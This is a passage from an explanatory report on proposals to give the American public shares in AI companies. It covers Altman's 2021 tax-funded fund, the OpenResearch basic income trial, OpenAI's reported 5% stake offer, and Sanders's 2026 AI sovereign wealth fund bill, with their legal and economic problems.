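Heritage Foundation's *The Direct Taxes Clause* explains that this would prevent Congress from taxing real estate at one rate nationwide. A state with 10% of the population would have to raise 10% of the money, whatever its land was worth, so states with less valuable land per person would need higher rates. If two states had equal populations, but land was worth $200,000 per person in one and $50,000 in the other, raising $5,000 per person would require a rate of 2.5% in the first and 10% in the second.

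Congress taxed land under this rule in the country's early years. *Federal Land Taxes in the United States* (Jones, 1934) describes a law that assigned each state a fixed sum and set the tax rate on its land to raise that amount. The United States has no federal land tax today, which the National Constitution Center attributes to the difficulty of meeting the rule.

It is less clear whether the rule covers the tax on companies. In 1895 the Supreme Court held that taxes on personal property, which includes shares, are also direct. The Sixteenth Amendment later exempted taxes on income, but a yearly tax on market value is hard to describe as an income tax. Congress might instead present it as an excise, a tax on a privilege such as doing business as a corporation. Some scholars want the Court to drop its 1895 holding on personal property. Brooks and Gamage, in *The Indirect Tax Canon, Apportionment,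 and Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax*, accept that nobody knows how the Court would decide, and advise Congress on how to write a law that accounts for this uncertainty.

If the company tax survived and the land tax did not, the fund would lose its main source of cash, and each adult would get about $8,500 a year, mostly in shares. Altman wants a constitutional amendment to limit the tax rates, and it could also exempt the land tax from the rule. But an amendment needs the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so the fund would be far harder to create than an ordinary tax.

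### Who would be paid, and would they still work?

OpenAI's charity is supposed to benefit all of humanity, but the fund would pay only American citizens. Jenny Xiao asked at the seminar what would happen to poorer countries, many of which have caught up by offering cheap labour that AI could make unnecessary. Altman said the world would eventually need a global solution and America could perhaps try a prototype. He later added, with low confidence, that low-wage countries might gain the most from AI because it would make things cheaper. Gale expected resources to flow towards the countries ahead in AI until there was a global solution. Nothing in the plan would offset this, even though some of the revenue would come from profits American companies earn abroad.

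Daniel Susskind raised what he calls the contribution problem. People feel solidarity partly because they see everyone doing their share through work and taxes, and payments to people who do not work could weaken that feeling. Altman agreed and said basic income was only half the solution, because people would also need meaning. He hoped they would find it in art, work for their communities and helping to decide what values AI should have. Gale said studies of basic income had found only a small drop in work, and that the government could add a wage subsidy to encourage employment.

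Altman had helped start a large test of this question. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments through OpenResearch, a nonprofit research group, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports its effects on work. Two charities chose 1,000 people at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants lived in Texas and Illinois, were aged 21 to 40, and had household incomes of at most three times the federal poverty line. The larger payment raised the average recipient's household income by about 40%.

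Compared with the control group, recipients worked one to two hours less a week and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Excluding the payments, their yearly income was about $1,800 lower. Other adults in the household also worked less, and each dollar of payments reduced the household's total other income by about 28 cents. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not find better jobs, and their well-being improved only in the first year.

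The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, reports in *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* that more time in education offset most of the drop in work among recipients in their 20s, and that recipients over 30 showed no detectable drop in employment. Vivalt and colleagues found no significant overall effect on degrees.

OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, which is more directly relevant to Susskind's worry, reports that recipients came to value work slightly more, by 2% on an index of survey answers. They also became more likely to support work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. But Susskind was also asking how people who work would feel about those who do not, which a survey of recipients cannot show.

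The trial's $12,000 a year is close to the $13,600 in Altman's calculation, so it is a useful comparison. The fund could reduce work more than the trial did, because its payments would be permanent and would go to people of all ages and incomes. Someone who would not leave a job for three years of income might leave one for a lifetime of it. If AI does take over most work, though, a small drop in working hours would matter much less than it does today.

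### Shares or cash?

Ben Garfinkel asked why the government should hand out shares when it could tax capital and hand out money. Gale thought the choice would make little difference at first but could matter over ten or twenty years, because people are more likely to hold on to shares than to save cash. Altman answered that someone given $3,000 in cash would resent Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, for getting richer if Amazon's share price then rose 25%, but would be pleased by the rise if they had been given an Amazon share instead.

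The trial supports half of Gale's argument, because cash did not turn recipients into owners. A companion *NBER Working Paper* on household finances found that they spent more and built up slightly more assets, but also took on more debt, so their net worth hardly changed. The trial did not test whether shares would have made them owners, and people who need money for rent or car repairs have good reason to sell shares as soon as they get them.

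Some landowners would have to sell shares to pay the tax. In Altman's calculation, a retired couple would receive $10,200 in cash and $17,000 in shares a year. If their land were worth $1 million, they would owe $25,000 in tax. Unless they had other income, they would have to sell most of that year's shares.

If everyone sold their shares, other investors would have to buy about $2.1 trillion of shares a year. The buyers would mostly be people in America and abroad who already have savings, so ownership would gradually return to them. Altman's ban would not prevent this, because it covers future payments, not shares people already have. The sellers would still have the money, and poverty would still fall. But the sellers would depend on next year's payment, and therefore on Congress keeping the tax. Someone who instead kept every share for ten years would own roughly $85,000 worth, before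 price changes and dilution.

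## The 2026 proposals for public shares in AI companies

Altman's 2021 plan needed Congress to tax every large company in America. In 2025, according to Semafor, he offered the Trump administration a smaller plan that depended mainly on willing companies, in which OpenAI would give the government some of its shares. He envisioned a cross between the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend, and Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created that year.

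### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI released a public version in April 2026 in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of ideas it called "intentionally early and exploratory". One was a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. The proposal is a few sentences long, and Gardels quotes it in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund could invest in both AI companies and firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Governments and AI companies would decide together how to finance it. The proposal does not specify the fund's size, manager or payout rate.

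Gardels supplies the missing detail from Altman's earlier proposal for a 2.5% tax on companies, while Semafor describes a fund of donated shares. The two funds would be very different because the tax would recur every year and a donation might happen only once.

The breadth of the investments is good because a fund that owned only AI developers would miss the gains that go to companies using AI.

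### The offer of 5%

News of Altman's private offer came out in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he had been pitching a government stake to officials well before Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced a rival plan on June 2. President Trump liked the idea. "The American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies," he said (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The companies would donate the shares, and industry sources told Fortune (2026) they expected stakes of between 1% and 5%.

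On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, and a new public investment vehicle would hold it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share, but it was not clear whether the others would agree.

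*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), an Axios report, cites a source who said the talks were very preliminary. One option was to put the shares into Trump Accounts. Those accounts can hold only funds that track a broad index of American shares, so Congress would have to change the law first. It is also unclear who would vote the shares and whether the government could sell them.

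### The Sanders bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, would make the transfer compulsory and ten times as large. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, the chips and other hardware for them, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. A company that also does other business would have 90 days to separate out its AI business, and the tax would then apply only to the AI business.

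The company would pay by issuing new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50%. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from a conservative think tank, gives an example. A company with 100 shares would have to create another 100, because 50 new ones would give the Treasury only a third of the total. Each existing shareholder's percentage would then fall by half. The OpenAI Foundation's stake, currently about 22% by the estimate given earlier, would fall to about 11%.

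The Treasury would receive half of each class of shares. At OpenAI this would apparently include the Foundation's Class N stock, so the Foundation could no longer by itself appoint the company's directors.

Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number. This would keep the public's stake at 50%, whereas a gift of 5% would shrink with each funding round. A company that underpaid would owe 60%.

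An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the House Speaker's. No more than four could belong to one party. Members would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court has been weakening such protections, so a president might be able to replace members for other reasons.

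The commission would vote all the fund's shares and place as many directors on each company's board as those votes allowed. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it placed could put these goals ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. The goals do not include a high return, although the public's payments would depend on the fund's value.

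Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs. It could send the money to people or spend it on health care, education, housing and the environment. Nobody would have a legal right to a cheque, a large difference from Altman's 2021 plan.

### What each person would get

Sanders expects the fund to hold $7 trillion at current valuations, enough to pay everyone in America over $1,000 a year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The table below compares this with the voluntary offer, assuming a population of 342 million and a 5% payout in every case. The third row covers a case in which several AI companies, worth $5 trillion in total, all match OpenAI's offer.

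| Public stake | Value of the fund | Value per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of OpenAI | $8.5 billion | $25 | $1.25 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of companies worth $5 trillion | $250 billion | $730 | $37 |
| Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $1,020 |

At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI has been seeking in its fundraising this autumn, the figures in the first two rows would be nearly 50% larger, but still tiny.

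The $7 trillion fund in the Sanders plan implies AI businesses worth $14 trillion. OpenAI's $852 billion is only 6% of that, so most of the money would have to come from other companies, probably mainly chipmakers and cloud providers.

Altman's 2021 tax would take about 5% of OpenAI in two years, the same share as the one-time offer. If the 2021 fund kept all its shares, it would take about 27 years to reach the 50% stake in Sanders's bill. A yearly tax would also cover companies founded later, as would the Sanders bill, which would tax each new company when it passed the revenue threshold. A single round of gifts would leave out any company founded afterward, even one that came to dominate AI in the 2030s.

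Even the largest of these payments is small compared with what people earn from work. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect. The Sanders fund's $350 billion a year is about 3% of that, and the payout on 5% of OpenAI is less than 0.02%. The commentary *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that a 5% fund is either based on hype or far too small to cover the damage. The payments would grow if AI companies captured much of what workers now earn, but the companies' value would have to rise about tenfold for the Sanders fund to pay each person $10,000 a year.

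Finding the cash would be hard too. Under the bill, the fund could not be forced to sell shares to pay the public. To collect $350 billion a year in dividends, it would need AI companies to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would receive the other half. That is more than all the companies in the S&P 500 paid in dividends in 2024, and OpenAI is still losing money. The commission could perhaps choose to sell shares, but it would lose votes with each sale. If it didn't sell, payments would start well below $1,000.

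### What if the shares are overvalued?

Fortune (2026) asked what would happen if AI companies turned out to be unprofitable and their share prices fell. Sanders's office was only partly right to answer that "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". The government could not lose invested money, because it would have paid nothing for its shares. But it would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any fall in value. If prices fell by 60%, the yearly payment would drop from $1,020 to about $410.

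Such payments can vary widely from year to year, as they have in Alaska. The bill's findings list dividends there of $3,284 per person in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025. Families can manage with an uneven bonus, but uneven payments are a poor way to fund health care or housing.

Overvalued shares could do more harm in a voluntary deal if the government gave something in return. If it promised lighter regulation in exchange for shares that later lost most of their value, the public might lose far more than it gained.

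Congress could avoid these problems by relying on existing taxes. The 21% federal corporate tax already gives the government a claim on AI profits about four times as large as a 5% stake would, without requiring it to value or vote any shares. Raising that rate by one percentage point would bring in over $10 billion a year, several times the $2.1 billion payout on 5% of OpenAI.

This is a strong argument against a 5% stake as a way to raise money. It is weaker against a 50% stake, which would give the public a claim on future profits and a vote on how companies behave. A profits tax is also easier to avoid than a tax paid in shares, as Altman argued in 2021, and its revenue goes into the general budget.

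### Can the government take and hold shares?

The government already owns shares in companies, including Intel and IBM (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). American Action Forum counts more than a dozen companies in which the Trump administration has taken stakes. Stan reports that no legal mechanism exists for passing the benefit to citizens. The Constitution allows the Treasury to spend money only when Congress has authorised it. A president might be able to accept OpenAI's gift without a new law, but could not pay citizens a dividend from it without one.

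A tax paid in shares would be unusual because Americans usually pay taxes in money. But in *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929), the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that made oyster packers give the state 10% of their empty shells. The Court reasoned that if the state could charge packers a percentage in money, it could also take the same percentage in shells.

AI companies could cite a later case, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court held that a federal programme requiring raisin growers to surrender part of their crop, 47% in one year, took their property and owed them compensation. The Court distinguished the oysters because they had originally belonged to Maryland. Shares in an AI company never belonged to the government. Sanders's side could reply that the raisin programme was not a tax, and perhaps also that AI is, in the bill's words, "a public resource"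 built from everyone's writing, art and code.

The bill also calls the tax an excise on AI activity, presumably to avoid the rule on direct taxes that threatens Altman's land tax. A court might disregard that label, since the tax would take half of a company whether its AI activity was just above the threshold or far above it.

### Would a government that owns shares still regulate?

The 5% offer became public days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Axios pointed out that a government with a stake would have a financial interest in its decision whether to limit a release. The Financial Times, quoted in *OpenAI bietet Trump-Regierung 5-Prozent-Beteiligung an* (2026), wrote that OpenAI was trying to "clear political obstacles by securing financial buy-in".

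The government's financial interest would be small. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose about $4 billion, very little for a government that spends around $7 trillion a year. The political interest could matter more, because a president who had given voters a stake in AI companies would not want to be blamed for lowering its value. Trump has said that if Americans benefit from AI's success, "they're going to like it better".

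The conflict would be much larger under the Sanders bill. A 10% fall in AI shares would cost the fund $700 billion and each person about $100 a year. Sanders replies that the shares come with votes, which the commission could use to block dangerous company decisions. This might work, but only if the commission cared more about safety than voters cared about their payments.

American Action Forum also worries that companies could use their government directors to lobby for rules that keep out new rivals, and that directors with the same goals on every board could lead competitors to act alike. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, though this seems hard to enforce. Large index funds already own shares in competing companies, but they do not place directors with a common mandate on all of those companies' boards.

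Another problem with a voluntary deal is that the company can ask for something in return. Prospect suggests that AI companies may be using the fund to fend off regulation, "maybe even as a bribe". The company and the administration would negotiate the terms, and a later administration could sell the shares or give them back. But a completed gift would be harder to reverse than OpenAI's profit cap in one respect, because the company could not take back shares the government already owned.

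### Nationalisation and investment

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, called Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. The bill would not fully nationalise the companies, because private owners would keep half of the shares and dividends. With exactly 50% of the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a shareholder majority but could not pass such a decision alone. It would still have more power over these companies than the government has over almost any other private business.

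The effect on investment depends on whether the tax is paid only once. A surprise tax on existing shares does little to discourage future work if nobody expects it to be repeated. But this tax would apply again whenever a company raised money. Suppose a company worth $10 billion raises another $1 billion. The fund owns half the company before and after, so its stake grows from $5 billion to $5.5 billion although it has put in nothing. New investors will pay only what their shares are worth, so the earlier private owners lose the $500 million. On the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026, those owners would have lost $61 billion.

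Established companies could borrow instead, but young ones often cannot. Some young companies would also sell themselves or stop growing just before they reached the threshold, because a company with $199 million in AI revenue would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its equity.

Analysts quoted by The Center Square predicted that companies would move abroad. Under the bill, a company that moved would still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers still ran it from the United States and it did significant business there. The bill makes an exception for companies with substantial business in their new country. It would do little about founders who started their next company abroad, because the United States could hardly force a foreign company with no American business to issue it shares.

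### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

OpenAI and the administration had not announced an agreement by early December 2026. Altman has moved far from the compulsory yearly tax he proposed in 2021, though he has kept talking to both sides. In June, he and Sanders discussed the overlap between their plans.

Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, but the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. According to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026), he has said he will reintroduce a different bill, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

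Sanders is also set to chair the Senate's health, education and labour committee. He could hold hearings there on who should own AI, but the Finance Committee handles tax bills in the Senate, and the Constitution requires them to start in the House. Trump could veto a bill that passed, and overriding him would take two thirds of each house. A gift of shares faces fewer obstacles, though Democratic-led committees will now be able to question OpenAI and the administration about what each expects from it.
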